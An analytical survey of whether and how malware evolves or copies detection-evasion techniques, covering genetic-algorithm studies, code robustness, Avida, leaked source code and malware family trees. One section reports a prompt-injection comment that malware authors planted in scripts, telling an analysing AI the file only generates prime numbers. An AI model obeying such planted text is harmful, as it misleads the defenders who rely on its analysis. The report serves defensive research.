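Peter Ferrie and Heather Shannon analyzed the worm for Virus Bulletin. The candidates were mathematical expressions, not worms, and a candidate was "fit" if it came close to undoing the worm's encryption. Finding a suitable one usually took 50 to 150 generations, and between five minutes and half a day. The worm then used that expression in its new decryptor. Ferrie and Shannon found the result no harder to detect than ordinary polymorphic code. Its heavy calculations worked well against emulators, but its ugly code made it recognizable.

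Selection did take place in the Zellome worm, but not for evading scanners, which played no part in it. The worm also evolved a new decryptor from scratch each time, so its copies inherited no more of their parent's disguise than those of an ordinary polymorphic virus.

Simile, the metamorphic virus that Spinellis singled out as hard to identify, came closer. According to Ferrie's *Flibi night* (2011), it used a weighting system to favour some traits over others. If copies pass such preferences on, scanners can select among them. But Simile's author had written all the traits in advance, and Ferrie points out that choosing among them can't produce new behaviour.

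### The proposal to borrow working code

In 2008 Iliopoulos and colleagues told a Virus Bulletin conference that malware could evolve. In their view, it already had replication and selection and lacked only functional variation.

Others had considered viruses that evolve by themselves and found them impractical. Spafford mentioned the possibility in 1994 but, according to Iliopoulos and colleagues, thought such a virus would have to be very large, perhaps larger than the operating system. Iliopoulos and colleagues group a 1993 paper by P.-M. Agapow, whose title is a question about whether evolution in computer viruses is inevitable, with work that imagined mutating a virus's machine code directly. They doubted this would succeed, because nearly every random change would break the virus.

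Their alternative was for malware to take in working code from the operating system or other programs. They compare this to bacteria exchanging small pieces of DNA. A whole working function is much less likely than a random change to break the program that receives it. Most additions would do nothing, but occasionally one might make the malware look more like a harmless program. Because antivirus companies try hard to avoid false alarms, this could be enough to get it past a behaviour monitor. Its descendants would then inherit the addition. They predict that behavioural detection "would quickly become ineffective" if malware could evolve this way.

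The paper argues that there would be enough time, citing an experiment in which *E. coli* bacteria evolved the ability to feed on citrate after about 31,500 generations. At one generation a minute, a computer virus would reach that number in 22 days. This comparison is too generous because, although a virus may be able to copy itself every minute on one computer, the same scanner checks all those copies and may remove them all if it recognises one. Selection across different scanners and users requires the virus to reach other computers, which can take much longer.

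A virus that gains a harmless function still has to copy itself, so a monitor that looks for copying will still detect it. Harmless functions would help more against a monitor that weighs evidence for and against a program, because they could outweigh the incriminating behaviour. Iliopoulos and colleagues acknowledged that signatures could target the component that takes in new code, although they thought the virus could disguise it. They also thought that evolution might mostly produce harmless forms, as it often does in biology, and that evolving malware might share some feature that antivirus companies could learn to detect.

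### Attempts after 2008

In *Evolvable Malware*, Noreen, Murtaza and colleagues (2009) described what they believed was the first empirical work on evolving computer viruses. They started from 15 variants of Bagle, a worm that spread by email, and represented each as a list of 14 settings, such as the date it stopped working and the subject line of its emails. A genetic algorithm then combined and altered these lists. A list's fitness was its resemblance to known Bagle variants, with an exact match scoring 1.

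The researchers kept some variants out of the fitness calculation to see whether the algorithm would rediscover them. In their largest population, of 2,000 candidates, about half the offspring matched a held-out variant. The algorithm drew its settings from a library of all the values that Bagle variants could use, which makes this result less surprising. It had to find the right combinations of values that people had already written.

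Noreen and colleagues also ran two antivirus products on samples of the results. AVG missed about 1 percent of one group, and Symantec missed 59 percent of another. But a file that a scanner misses may not work, and they say the only way to find out is to run it. Symantec identified another 14 percent as Sality, a virus that was not part of the experiment. Sality infects program files, so it may have got into the samples by accident, much as Pinfi got into worms.

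Selection in this study therefore favoured programs that resembled old malware. Removal favours almost the opposite, since antivirus companies already know the old variants. In a follow-up, Noreen, Murtaza and colleagues (2009) evolved simple viruses that infect COM files, an old type of DOS program. Many of the results were valid viruses, and antivirus software missed about 7 percent of the evolved malware.

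In a 2023 study summarised in Edinburgh Napier University's *Research Output*, Babaagba and Wylie evolved variants of Dougalek, a program that steals personal information, and measured how well they avoided detection. The variants evaded 63 percent of antivirus engines on average. In all these studies, however, researchers set up the process and chose what to measure, and the malware did not have to spread among real users to reproduce.

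Sperl (2011), in *Taking the redpill*, came closer to letting programs evolve by themselves. His programs, written in a language designed to withstand errors, copied themselves within a folder on a Windows computer, with random errors that their offspring inherited. Separate guard programs closed the ones that crashed or got stuck, and thinned out the population when it grew too large.

At the end of the first long run, after several hundred generations, Sperl unexpectedly found that every file was identical. A mutation had disabled the part of the program that introduced mutations. This mutant's offspring all worked, while other programs kept producing broken ones, so its descendants took over. The change arose by chance, the copies inherited it, and it made them more successful, which is all that evolution by natural selection requires.

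The programs, however, evolved to stop varying. That was an advantage in a folder without scanners, but identical copies are also the easiest for a scanner to detect by signature. Sperl then added a guard program that deleted some of the clones, and variation continued. After an estimated 400 to 600 generations, 100 sampled files differed from the original in 192 places on average. Many of the changes were in parts of the file that the program didn't use. Of the two changes that Sperl describes in detail, one had no effect and the other allowed three extra characters in file names.

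Each file was only about six kilobytes, so if Spafford thought a program had to be enormous to inherit random changes, he was wrong. But Sperl does not report that his programs gained any new ability, and gaining one was the harder part of what Spafford had in mind.

A virus called Flibi then used a similar approach outside the laboratory. Ferrie described its aim as evolving new behaviour to evade detection. Its mutations were often fatal, partly because they could damage the section of the file that Windows needs to run it. Ferrie expected random deletions to eventually reduce the virus to the minimum it needed to copy itself, much as macro viruses had devolved. He also thought good generic detection could wipe it out before it changed beyond recognition.

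Later that year, Ferrie (2011) analyzed a second version in *Flibi*. This version could copy a few bytes from other files into itself. Iliopoulos and colleagues had proposed something similar with complete functions, which are much more likely to do something useful than a few random bytes. Flibi still depended on a small piece of ordinary machine code to translate the rest. Scanners could look for that piece, and mutations in it were often lethal. Ferrie called the new version "more like a life form than ever before" and compared it to the cane toad, which is well armoured but has a soft underbelly.

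Flibi could mutate without further human help, and its copies could inherit the mutations. In his articles, Ferrie describes what the code could do but not what became of it, and he names no descendant that escaped scanners because of a mutation.

The 2008 prediction remains untested, because it applied only if malware could evolve, and none of these programs evolved a way around behavioural detection. Security products still rely on behavioural detection, which doesn't refute the argument but does mean that anyone who expected evolving malware soon after 2008 was mistaken.

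### How brittle is machine code?

The usual explanation for these failures is that ordinary programs can't survive random changes. Iliopoulos and colleagues put the share of harmless changes at a fraction of a percent for x86, far below the 10 to 40 percent they considered ideal for evolution. Harmless changes are useful because they give later changes more starting points.

They extrapolated the x86 figure from redcode, a language from early experiments with self-copying programs. *Design of Evolvable Computer Languages* (Ofria, Adami and Collier, 2002) did not test x86, but found that more than 99.7 percent of the mutations that affected working redcode were harmful. Each redcode instruction is bundled with the data it acts on, and a random change to either seldom makes sense with the other. x86 has the same drawback, so it is reasonable to expect it to be brittle too.

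Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Software Mutational Robustness*. They made random changes to 22 programs, including widely used ones such as the search tool grep, and ran each altered program on its set of tests. On average, 36.8 percent of the altered programs still passed every test. To avoid inflating the figure, they changed only code that the tests ran.

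These results are compatible because the researchers made different kinds of changes. Schulte and colleagues copied, deleted or swapped whole statements or instructions, which sometimes makes no difference to what a program does. A random error in a program file can alter part of an instruction, turning it into a different one or into nonsense. Because x86 instructions vary in length, the error can also change where the computer starts reading the next one. Schulte and colleagues also made their changes before the final program was assembled, so the assembler could adjust the jumps from one part to another, which doesn't happen when an error damages a virus's finished file.

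A program can also pass its tests without behaving identically to the original. For the larger programs, the tests covered only part of the code. To check whether poor tests explained their result, Schulte and colleagues included small sorting programs whose tests covered every instruction. About 27 percent of the changes to these were still harmless. They then examined 35 harmless variants of one sorting program by hand and found that all of them sorted correctly, though some printed different spacing or did unnecessary work. *A Journey Among Java Neutral Program Variants* (2019) also concluded that this tolerance is an inherent property of software.

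Sperl provides the only figure here for self-copying x86 programs. He studied an earlier program that mutated its own machine code, and compared the mutations that had persisted in the code with those in unused parts of the file, where they were harmless. At the rate seen in the unused bytes, the 683 bytes of code would have collected about 87 mutations. He found 10, so about 11.5 percent had been tolerable. The sample is small, but 11.5 percent is far above a fraction of a percent.

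He also calculated 42 percent for his special language. He used 0.092 mutations per unused byte, but his own counts give 0.062, which would raise the result to about 62 percent. Either way, the special language appears to have been much more tolerant than x86.

| Code | Kind of change | Test of tolerance | Share tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redcode programs | random mutations in working code | no harm to replication | under 0.3% |
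| Self-copying x86 program | random errors in the file | mutation persisted, compared with unused bytes | about 11.5% |
| 22 ordinary programs | whole statements or instructions copied, deleted or swapped | program passed all its tests | 36.8% |

Even if few random errors are harmless to a virus, a mutated copy could occasionally escape detection, as happened with CIH. Suppose a virus is 3,000 bytes long and a scanner checks 20 of them. A random one-byte error has a 1 in 150 chance of landing in the signature. If 11.5 percent of such errors are harmless to the virus, about one error in 1,300 produces a working copy that the scanner misses. If only 0.3 percent are harmless, one error in 50,000 does. At either rate, a virus with millions of copies could produce one that the scanner misses, depending on how often copying goes wrong.

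An accidental change that let one copy of a virus escape detection would not protect it for long, because one more signature would catch all of that copy's descendants. Escaping again would take another rare accident, whereas a programmer can make the same change in minutes. The brittleness of code therefore matters mainly because it slows evolution, and malware has to keep up with antivirus companies that constantly update their products.

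### Evolution in Avida

Avida is a research system in which small programs, called digital organisms, copy themselves inside a simulated computer. An organism copies its code one instruction at a time and occasionally makes an error, which its offspring inherit. Each organism has its own protected space, so a faulty one can't overwrite its neighbours. The organisms compete for room, and those that solve simple logic problems receive extra processing time, so they copy themselves faster.

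The designers of such systems deliberately avoided the weaknesses of ordinary code. *Learning and Complexity in Genetic Auto-Adaptive Systems* explains that evolving programs by random mutation "appears doomed" in most languages, because so few of the possible programs work. Tierra, a predecessor of Avida, has 32 instructions, one for each possible combination of five binary digits, so changing any digit produces another valid instruction.

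A change that produces a valid instruction can still break a program. The organism that Ofria and colleagues wrote by hand to start their experiments tolerated only 0.5 percent of single changes, barely better than redcode, which they blamed on "clumsy human design". Avida's standard language has 28 instructions, so an organism with 100 of them has 2,700 possible single changes, and about 14 of those would have been harmless. The hand-written organism's descendants still became more tolerant and more successful. In runs with the standard language, leaving out those that got stuck early, their average fitness ended up about 75 times that of the original. Ofria and colleagues also ran redcode programs in Avida, in 100 trials of at least 2,000 generations each, and saw no significant adaptation.

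A low tolerance at the start was therefore not enough to prevent evolution. The language, the population of 3,600 organisms and the rewards for simple tasks on the way to harder ones all mattered. Malware populations are large enough, but they lack intermediate rewards, because a virus with half of a new disguise usually gains nothing until it has the other half.

Adaptations in Avida could also limit later evolution. Many organisms evolved a shortcut for calculating their own length, which let them copy themselves faster but made it hard for later generations to grow or shrink. Similarly, the mutation that stopped further mutations in Sperl's clones helped them at once but left them unable to adapt.

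In the Avida experiment that most resembles antivirus scanning, Ofria tried to stop his organisms from evolving faster replication. In an account he contributed to a collection of surprising results, he describes testing every new mutant in a separate environment and removing it if it copied itself faster than its parent. This worked at first, but then replication rates began to rise again. The organisms had evolved to recognise the inputs used in the test and to stop replicating when they received them. They therefore avoided removal and went back to copying themselves quickly in the main population.

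Some viruses also behave differently inside an emulator, but in the known cases a programmer anticipated the test and wrote the response. In the Avida organisms, random errors produced a similar response, offspring inherited it, and it spread because Ofria was removing the organisms that lacked it.

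## How did methods of avoiding detection pass from one program to another?

Encryption, polymorphic decryptors and tricks against emulators spread from one virus to another mainly because people copied them. Random errors when viruses replicated produced few useful disguises. A virus writer could copy a block of code from an existing virus, attach a module that somebody else had released, or read about a technique and write a new version of it. Researchers can find copied blocks and modules years later, but a technique rewritten from a description leaves almost no shared code, so studies of shared code underestimate how much virus writers took from each other.

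### From Vienna to 1260

The first polymorphic virus, 1260, descended from a listing in a book. Solomon, in *A Brief History of PC Viruses*, traces it to a virus that was spreading in Vienna in 1987 inside a program called Charlie. The programmer Ralf Burger got a copy and gave it to Bernd Fix, who disassembled it, turning the machine code back into instructions a programmer could read. According to Solomon, nobody had done this to a virus before. Burger printed the disassembly in his book, with a few changes to make the virus less infectious. The original also altered about one file in eight so that it restarted the computer. Burger or Fix replaced the restart code with five spaces, which made those files freeze the computer instead.

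When Washburn turned Vienna's code into the polymorphic virus 1260, he kept the odd timestamp that later helped researchers identify the new virus. He also kept Vienna's poor way of spreading. Vienna did not stay in memory, and it looked for a new program to infect only when the user ran an infected one. Solomon thinks this is why Washburn's viruses never spread well.

In April 1990, Virus Bulletin named Ghostballs and Lisbon as two more viruses based on the book's listing. A Bulgarian with the initials TP had also made at least three modified versions of Vienna, but the magazine could not tell whether he had worked from the book or from a copy of the virus. Researchers can therefore tell from shared code that two viruses are related without knowing how the code passed between them.

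Washburn published his source code, and antivirus researchers expected imitators. As far as Solomon could tell, many virus writers used Washburn's idea but none used his code. One of the most popular techniques of the 1990s therefore came from viruses that barely reproduced, and comparing code would not reveal that origin.

### Engines, exchanges and kits

Dark Avenger made polymorphism easier to copy by separating it from any particular virus. His mutation engine was an object file, compiled code that other virus writers could link to their own without knowing how the engine worked. According to The Christian Science Monitor, he included the number of a bulletin board for technical support.

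Few writers used Dark Avenger's engine, because a single detector could catch everything built with it. Several wrote their own engines instead. In 1993 a member of the Dutch group Trident released the Trident Polymorphic Engine, which Solomon considered much harder to detect reliably than Dark Avenger's. The group released improved versions, and a writer from another group modified version 1.4 for a virus called PoetCode. Other groups released their own engines within months. These writers had copied the idea of a separate engine from Dark Avenger, and they could see from his experience that using the same code as everyone else was risky.

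Virus writers also traded complete viruses. The first virus exchange bulletin board opened in Bulgaria in 1990. Anyone who uploaded a virus could download another, and anyone who uploaded a new one got full access. Solomon points out that a visitor could download source code, make a few simple changes and upload the result as a new virus. The access rule therefore rewarded changes whether or not they helped a virus spread or escape detection, which probably explains some of the growth in the number of known viruses.

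In August 1992 a writer called Nowhere Man released the Virus Creation Laboratory, a construction kit that assembled viruses from ready-made parts. A similar kit, the Phalcon/Skism Mass-Produced Code Generator, soon followed. Users no longer had to know how to program, and within a year they had made dozens of viruses with the two kits.

Copying can inflate virus counts, as it did for an English group called the Association of Really Cruel Viruses (ARCV). *A brief history of UK virus programming* reports that most antivirus lists had about 100 viruses under the group's name, but that other programmers had altered most of the viruses it wrote. Solomon credits the group with a few dozen viruses in about three months. When police arrested its members in early 1993, The Independent reported that they had written between 30 and 50. If that is right, at least half of the 100 were other people's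 versions. The group had made copying easy by publishing a newsletter with source code and disassemblies.

### Leaked source code

Source code is much easier to modify than a compiled program, because it usually still has the names and comments its author used. *Phylogenetic Comparisons of Malware* (Walenstein, Hayes and Lakhotia, 2007) gives two examples from the 2000s, Bagle and Agobot. The source code of both became public, and parts of it then appeared in other malware.

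The best-documented leak is that of the source code for Mirai, a program that infected devices such as internet-connected cameras and made them attack other computers on command. In 2016 one of these attacks disrupted Twitter, Netflix and Reddit. Other people used the leaked code to make many variants. *MalTree* (Amalan, Smaragdakis and Viering, 2026) searched several of Mirai's relatives for the names of its functions, which are named blocks of code that each do one job. Mirai has 37 functions for attacking targets, scanning for new victims and shutting down other programs.

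A later program, MooBot, has 14 of those 37 functions under the same names, including all the attack functions, and adds several new attack methods. It also contains a Mirai function whose name refers to gdb, a tool that analysts use to run a program step by step. Whoever made MooBot therefore seems to have copied Mirai's protection against analysis along with the rest of the code.

Bashlite and Mirai share functions for scanning and for shutting down other programs, but Bashlite has none of Mirai's attack functions. Mirai's developers had borrowed the scanning code from Bashlite. Other programs were in turn derived from Mirai, and these could contain code that originated elsewhere.

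Shared function names are good evidence of a relationship between two programs because their programmers are unlikely to have chosen the same 14 by chance. The absence of shared names is much weaker evidence against a relationship, since a programmer can remove the names before releasing a program. Broader comparisons can miss a relationship too. Amalan and colleagues listed the functions that each program imports or makes available to other code, then divided the number on both programs' lists by the number on either. Mirai and a close variant called Okiru scored 0.82, while Mirai and MooBot scored 0.04. MooBot had been built with a different standard library, whose functions far outnumbered the ones MooBot had taken from Mirai.

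### Working out who copied from whom

IBM built its family signatures with software that compared large collections of viruses and picked out the pieces that related ones shared. Kephart and colleagues called these pieces viral "genes" and used them to catch variants that nobody at IBM had seen before.

Goldberg, Goldberg and colleagues (1998), in *Constructing computer virus phylogenies*, tried to work out the order in which code was copied between viruses. A phylogeny is a diagram of descent, like the family trees biologists draw for species. The researchers treated any sequence of 20 bytes or more as a possible sign of copying if it occurred in at least two viruses but in no legitimate program. Because two programmers are very unlikely to write the same 20 bytes independently, the method assumes that somebody wrote each fragment once and that it reached every other virus containing it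 by copying.

Programs assembled from several sources don't fit a biologist's tree, which usually gives each species one parent. Suppose virus X contains fragments 1 and 2, virus Y contains 2 and 3, and virus Z contains 1 and 3. Each pair shares a fragment that the third virus lacks, so there must have been copying between every pair. A tree connecting three viruses has room for only two of these three links. In one possible history, Y's author took fragment 2 from X, and Z's author later took fragment 1 from X and fragment 3 from Y, which gives Z two parents.

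Goldberg and colleagues allowed each virus any number of parents and looked for the diagram with the fewest links. Under a widely believed assumption, no fast method can guarantee a diagram that comes even fairly close to that minimum. More than one diagram may also have the fewest links. In the example, any of the three viruses could have come first, and only outside evidence such as release dates could show which one did.

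The method also requires a nearly complete collection of viruses. If X, Y and Z all descended from an unknown fourth virus that contained all three fragments, each would need only one parent. Goldberg and colleagues ruled out such missing ancestors because antivirus companies shared their samples and the history was short. That reasoning was sound enough for the viruses of the 1990s, but less so for later malware that its writers kept private.

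### What 456 programs had in common

In *The MalSource Dataset*, Calleja, Tapiador and Caballero (2018) studied copying in malware source code. They collected 456 samples from 428 malware families, dating from 1975 to 2016, and made sure each one worked. About 70 percent were viruses. To find copied passages, they compared the text of every pair of programs written in the same language, counting matches of at least ten lines in assembly language and five in C or C++. They also used Deckard, a tool that compares the structure of code, so it can recognise a copied passage even after someone has renamed everything in it.

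Deckard found 7,655 matches among the 115 C and C++ programs, but the researchers checked them and found that 87 percent were false. The tool ignores the values in the code, so it matched an instruction that copies a worm to a new file with one that adds an entry to a table. Only about 6 percent of the text comparison's matches were false. Both methods found nearly 1,000 real matches, so copying was common even in this small collection.

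Some of the copied code helped malware avoid detection. Two viruses, Antares and Vampiro, had the same polymorphic engine. Two others shared a packer, a tool that compresses or encrypts a program and adds code to restore it when it runs. Another pair contained the same list of antivirus programs to shut down. But when Calleja and colleagues classified 100 matches from each of the two language groups, only eight in one group and nine in the other were methods of resisting analysis. Most of the rest did the malware's actual work, such as infecting files, or handled routine tasks.

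The matches in code for resisting analysis were the longest on average, at about 2,587 lines for C and C++, but a few extreme cases dominate that figure. The longest match in the collection was a packer of 22,709 lines, which alone would bring the average of nine matches to more than 2,500. The writers had pasted in a finished packing program as a long list of numbers, so it was not really source code and they did not need to understand how it worked.

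The longest match in assembly language was a metamorphic engine of 10,917 lines, shared by Simile and a virus called MetaPHOR. But Calleja and colleagues give the same length for the whole of Simile, and they list the two among pairs known to have the same author or belong to the same family. Simile and MetaPHOR are therefore probably one virus under two names, so the match doesn't show whether other writers adopted the engine.

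Most copying occurred between programs written within one to four years of each other. Calleja and colleagues suggest that the same author may have worked on both programs, or that groups shared code among themselves. Either explanation would fit evasion code, which becomes less useful once scanners recognise it. The short interval could also partly reflect the collection, because more than 60 percent of the samples come from 1995 to 2005.

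Some of the copied code in malware came from legitimate software. Calleja and colleagues compared their collection with ten legitimate projects and found shared passages in four. In three of these, the shared code came from zlib, a free and widely used compression library. Two malicious programs that contain the same library of this kind may be otherwise unrelated.

The collection is also far from a random sample. Malware authors rarely release their source code, and what becomes public is mostly older viruses. Sophisticated programs, such as those used for targeted attacks, are largely missing. Calleja and colleagues therefore describe the kinds of code people copied but do not estimate whether copying became more common.

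### Inherited bugs

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *MASCOT*, assembled a much larger collection, with 6,032 Windows programs from the code-sharing site GitHub. They used Deckard to compare individual functions in the 2,259 programs written in C or C++, then used dates to decide which program had copied from which. They also checked these programs for known types of programming mistakes.

A shared bug can be better evidence of copying than shared code that works. Two programmers may write similar working code because it is the obvious way to do something. A bug gives neither of them an advantage, so if both programs contain the same strange bug, one programmer probably copied the other.

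Li and colleagues looked for bugs in the worm Mydoom and the 20 programs that reused its code most. One of these bugs occurs when a programmer asks for the size of a block of data but gets the size of its address instead. The program may then process only the first four or eight bytes of the block.

| Bug | 20 programs that reused Mydoom's code most | All 2,259 C and C++ programs |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the address instead of the data | 13 (65%) | 161 (7.1%) |
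| Use of an address that points to nothing | 14 (70%) | 692 (30.6%) |
| Both | 10 (50%) | 137 (6.0%) |

If the 20 programs had been typical, only one or two would have had the first bug. Thirteen had it, which is far too many to be chance, so copying is a better explanation than 13 programmers making the same mistake independently.

The 20 programs may share bugs for reasons other than inheritance or chance. Li and colleagues picked them for their similarity to Mydoom, so the programs may also resemble each other in age, length or purpose. Longer programs have more places for bugs, and some mistakes were more common in certain styles of programming. The second bug is weaker evidence of inheritance because nearly a third of all the programs had it. To confirm that a bug was inherited, we would need more than the published figures, which count bugs per program. We would want to find the bug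 in the same copied function as in Mydoom, and preferably see that similar programs without Mydoom's code usually lack it.

Li and colleagues trace other code over much longer periods than Calleja and colleagues did. Parts of viruses and worms from around 2000 seem to reappear in keyloggers, backdoors and other malware for more than two decades. Functions from a 2009 program called XOR-USB turn up in programs from 2010, 2016 and 2021. Some of these programs still had the original function names, yet more than 70 antivirus engines on VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many engines at once, failed to detect them. Old code can evidently still escape detection, at least in programs that few people have encountered.

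Some of these connections are less convincing. One function supposedly copied from XOR-USB is WinMainCRTStartup, but this is the standard name in Microsoft's programming tools for the starting point of a Windows program, so many unrelated programs have a function with the same name. Deckard's structural matches can also be wrong, as the 87 percent rate of false matches in MalSource showed. Li and colleagues compared functions rather than whole files, so their error rate may differ, but they acknowledge that false matches could distort the lines of descent.

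GitHub also limits the number of results it shows per search, which is one reason most of the collection dates from 2014 to 2025. A project's date may be when someone uploaded an old program, rather than when it was written. Li and colleagues found that programs related to much older viruses peaked unusually in 2016, and inferred that malware authors had been reusing old code on a large scale. Someone uploading a collection of old code could produce the same peak.

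MASCOT's search method also made copying look more common. After finding a malicious program, the researchers looked for modified versions of it and for other projects by the same people. They removed copies with only trivial changes, but the search still favoured programs related to ones they already had. People who put malware on GitHub also make it easy to copy, which a writer who sells malware privately has good reason to avoid. MASCOT therefore can't show how much copying there is in malware generally.

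### Family trees from finished programs

Finished programs avoid some of these biases because researchers can collect them from infected computers and antivirus companies. But the number of different files is a poor measure of how often anyone changed the malware. In *Malware Lineage in the Wild* (2017), Ul Haq, Chica and colleagues unpacked 7,793 files from ten malware families and treated any that contained the same set of functions as one version. On average, there were 26 times fewer versions than files. The 1,354 files in the Sytro family, for example, were only six versions.

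In the Picsys malware family, five files contained the same 16 functions, and 95 others contained those 16 plus another 351. A programmer almost certainly added the new functions, because no copying error adds hundreds of working functions at once. A study that treated all 131 Picsys files as separate descendants would greatly overestimate how much the family had evolved, since Ul Haq and colleagues identified only three versions.

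Amalan and colleagues built the largest tree so far, with 103,883 programs from 538 families, first reported between 2010 and 2023. They ran the programs in simulated computers and recorded what the programs did and the contents of memory, which exposes code that a packer has hidden. Software converted these records into 1,000 numbers for each program, and a method from biology repeatedly joined the programs or groups whose numbers suggested the closest relationship.

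To test the tree, the researchers compared pairs of programs that branched off from the same point. The program on the shorter branch should be older, because it has changed less since the split. The dates when the programs were first submitted to VirusTotal matched this order in 87 percent of pairs, compared with about 50 percent for random guesses. That figure came from using the earliest program as the root of the tree. Placing the root at the midpoint of the longest path lowered it to 63 percent.

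Correctly ordering the programs by date also doesn't show that one author copied from another. A tree built this way has to attach every family somewhere, even one with no relatives in the collection. Amalan and colleagues found Mirai linked to Conti, Turla and Rdat, three families that share none of its distinctive functions. These links were weaker than the documented ones, but there is no established cutoff for deciding which links are real.

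A tree also allows each program only one parent, so it represents borrowed code poorly. Amalan and colleagues' tree shows Bashlite as Mirai's closest descendant, although Mirai's authors had borrowed code from Bashlite. Later versions of Bashlite might well contain code copied from Mirai, but a tree cannot show copying in both directions. Their tree also lists Gafgyt as a separate family, although many researchers use that name for Bashlite. Amalan and colleagues relied on the names that antivirus companies assign, which are often inconsistent.

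Some malware families changed more than ten times as fast as others. This difference mostly reflects how often people revised the code and how much they changed each time, whereas in biology it might suggest different mutation rates.

The tree also leaves out malware that nobody had detected, so it may miss the most successful methods of avoiding detection.

### A comment addressed to AI

A recent case lets us follow one technique almost word for word. Many companies now use language models to examine suspicious files, and some malware authors put text in their programs to influence the result. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), written for the security group Cisco Talos, describes how one such text spread.

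The earliest example that Fetterman found is Fruitshell, a short script that lets an attacker control a computer remotely. It starts with a comment, which the computer ignores when it runs the script. The comment is a note to any AI that it need not analyse the file because the script only generates prime numbers, but the script contains no code for doing so.

Over the next 15 months, Cisco Talos found the same comment in nine other scripts from at least four different people or groups. None of the scripts was a version of Fruitshell. The writers could have used more plausible comments that matched their scripts, but they kept the claim about prime numbers. They are very unlikely to have come up with identical wording independently.

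The comment may not have helped them much. In tests by Cisco Talos, the best such techniques influenced the result in the attacker's favour about 35 percent of the time. An attacker might still find that worthwhile, because adding a comment takes almost no effort. But Fetterman points out that the text has to be readable to influence a language model, so ordinary software can find it too. Anyone who copies a known comment word for word gives scanners an ideal signature for detecting the file.

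Exact copies are the easiest to find, and Cisco Talos was searching for text of this kind. Some malware writers may have reworded the comment or thought of the same trick themselves, and their scripts would be harder to connect to Fruitshell. The nine scripts show that people copied the comment, but they don't show what share of such comments are copies.

### How this differs from biological inheritance

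Most of these changes were made for a purpose. Okiru's author adapted Mirai to run on another kind of processor, and Trident's programmers wrote their engine to defeat scanners. Natural selection usually works with mutations that arise whether or not they are useful, whereas a virus writer can reject bad ideas before releasing anything and so avoid many of the failures that random mutation would produce. The writer may still misjudge what will work, as the small number of viruses built with Dark Avenger's engine suggests.

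Writers can also combine code from unrelated programs. Goldberg and colleagues compare this to bacteria, which sometimes acquire genes from other bacteria through the viruses that infect them. A bacterium can only acquire DNA that reaches it, but a programmer can take code from a virus that disappeared years ago, as long as a copy survives in a book or an archive. Burger's listing of Vienna, for example, would have survived even if antivirus software had removed the virus from every computer.

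A technique can also spread without helping the programs that use it. Suppose 10 of 100 malicious scripts contain a useless comment, and each of the 100 is the basis for one new script. If the 10 scripts based on ones with the comment keep it, and programmers add it to nine of the other 90 because they have seen it elsewhere, its share rises from 10 to 19 percent. In the Price equation, the selection term is zero because every script had one successor. The whole increase of 0.09 is in the transmission term, because nine new scripts have a comment that the scripts they were based on lacked.

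We could instead count a script as a parent of every script whose author copied its comment. Scripts with the comment would then have more offspring, and selection would favour whatever made people copy it. People might copy it because it has a reputation for defeating AI analysis, because the idea is clever, or because it is easy to find on GitHub. They might also copy it because the original script avoided removal, but they may not know how successful the original was.

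To find out how much removal influenced copying, researchers would have to compare how often people copied techniques before and after scanners could detect them. MalSource, MASCOT and MalTree don't include when scanners first detected each technique. Virus writers' reluctance to use Dark Avenger's engine suggests that detection mattered. But other writers didn't reuse Washburn's decryptor code even while many scanners still missed his viruses, which suggests the opposite.

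## What persists when individual files are quickly replaced?

A polymorphic virus carries its mutation engine because it has to copy itself on other people's computers. This helped antivirus researchers, since every infected file gave them the engine to study. Attackers who distribute malware from their own servers can keep the engine there. They repack the program on the server by encrypting it again and adding a decryptor, and send victims only the result. Antivirus researchers call this server-side polymorphism.

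### Storm

The best-known early example of rapid file replacement was Storm, a botnet, or network of infected computers under remote control. In 2007 its operators sent emails on constantly changing themes, each with a link to a malicious program. Mathur and Kapoor (2007) monitored thousands of addresses that hosted these programs for *Exploring the evolutionary patterns of Tibs-packed executables*. The servers used a private packer called Tibs to produce a modified file about every 15 minutes. Some parts of the file changed much more often than others.

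| Part of the file | How often it changed |
|---|---|
| Encryption key | a couple of times an hour |
| Instructions in the decryptor | every couple of days |
| Calculation the decryptor performed | after anything from a week to over a month |
| Program underneath | on the order of months |

Stewart (2008) gives the figure for the underlying program in *Inside the Storm* and puts the interval between changes to the packing code at ten minutes. A new key was enough to make a new file, because the encrypted program took up most of it. The decryptor stayed the same apart from the key, so a signature for it could catch all these files until the decryptor's instructions changed too, after a day or two.

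Emulation could work for longer, since the underlying program rarely changed. But Tibs included defences against emulators. For example, it called a Windows function with meaningless inputs and used the resulting error code as part of the decryption key, so the program would decrypt to nonsense if an emulator didn't return the right code. Iliopoulos and colleagues add that the attackers regularly changed which Windows functions they used, so that scanners couldn't recognise the files by those functions.

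Mathur and Kapoor ran 60 of the files through 26 scanners immediately after downloading them. Many of the detections came from heuristics, which are rules that look for generally suspicious features. Far fewer came from signatures that identified the malware correctly, and no product identified it consistently. Packing also worked against the attackers, because it can make a file look more suspicious.

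An analyst could take apart the generator in Memorial, the Windows 95 virus, and list all 96 decryptors. Storm's files contained no generator, so a researcher could collect them for a month and still not know what the server would produce next. Mathur and Kapoor suggested that a signature should at least cover everything the server generated without human help, but they could not tell how much of the process was automatic.

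The disguise was not inherited either. An infected computer could send spam or relay web traffic for the operators, so a file that escaped detection helped the botnet recruit more computers. But the new victims downloaded whatever version the server was offering at the time, rather than a copy of the file that had escaped detection.

Other botnets worked the same way. Lavasoft's *Detecting Polymorphic Malware* names Shiz, Carberp and Dorkbot, which stole banking credentials. It reports that most scanners typically missed a newly released copy. Lavasoft, which sold security software, illustrated this with a single Shiz file, so "most" is not a measured average.

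### What the daily counts measure

Antivirus companies now find far more new files than anyone could examine by hand. Kaspersky's products detected an average of 522,000 new malicious files a day in 2026, according to CNews' *Решения «Лаборатории Касперского» ежедневно обнаруживают 522 тыс. новых вредоносных файлов* (2026). That was 4.4 percent more than the 2025 average of 500,000 reported in Kaspersky's *The number of the year* (2025). IBM counted about six new virus strains a day in 1997. The 2026 figure is about 87,000 times as large, but IBM counted strains, and one strain can include many different files.

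The number of files depends on the server's settings. A server that replaces the file every 15 minutes produces 96 files a day, while one that repacks the program for every download produces 10,000 files if 10,000 people download it. The underlying program is the same in both cases. Computerwoche's *RSA*, a report from a security conference, reports more than 40,000 Storm variants, many of which had stopped circulating by the time a signature was available.

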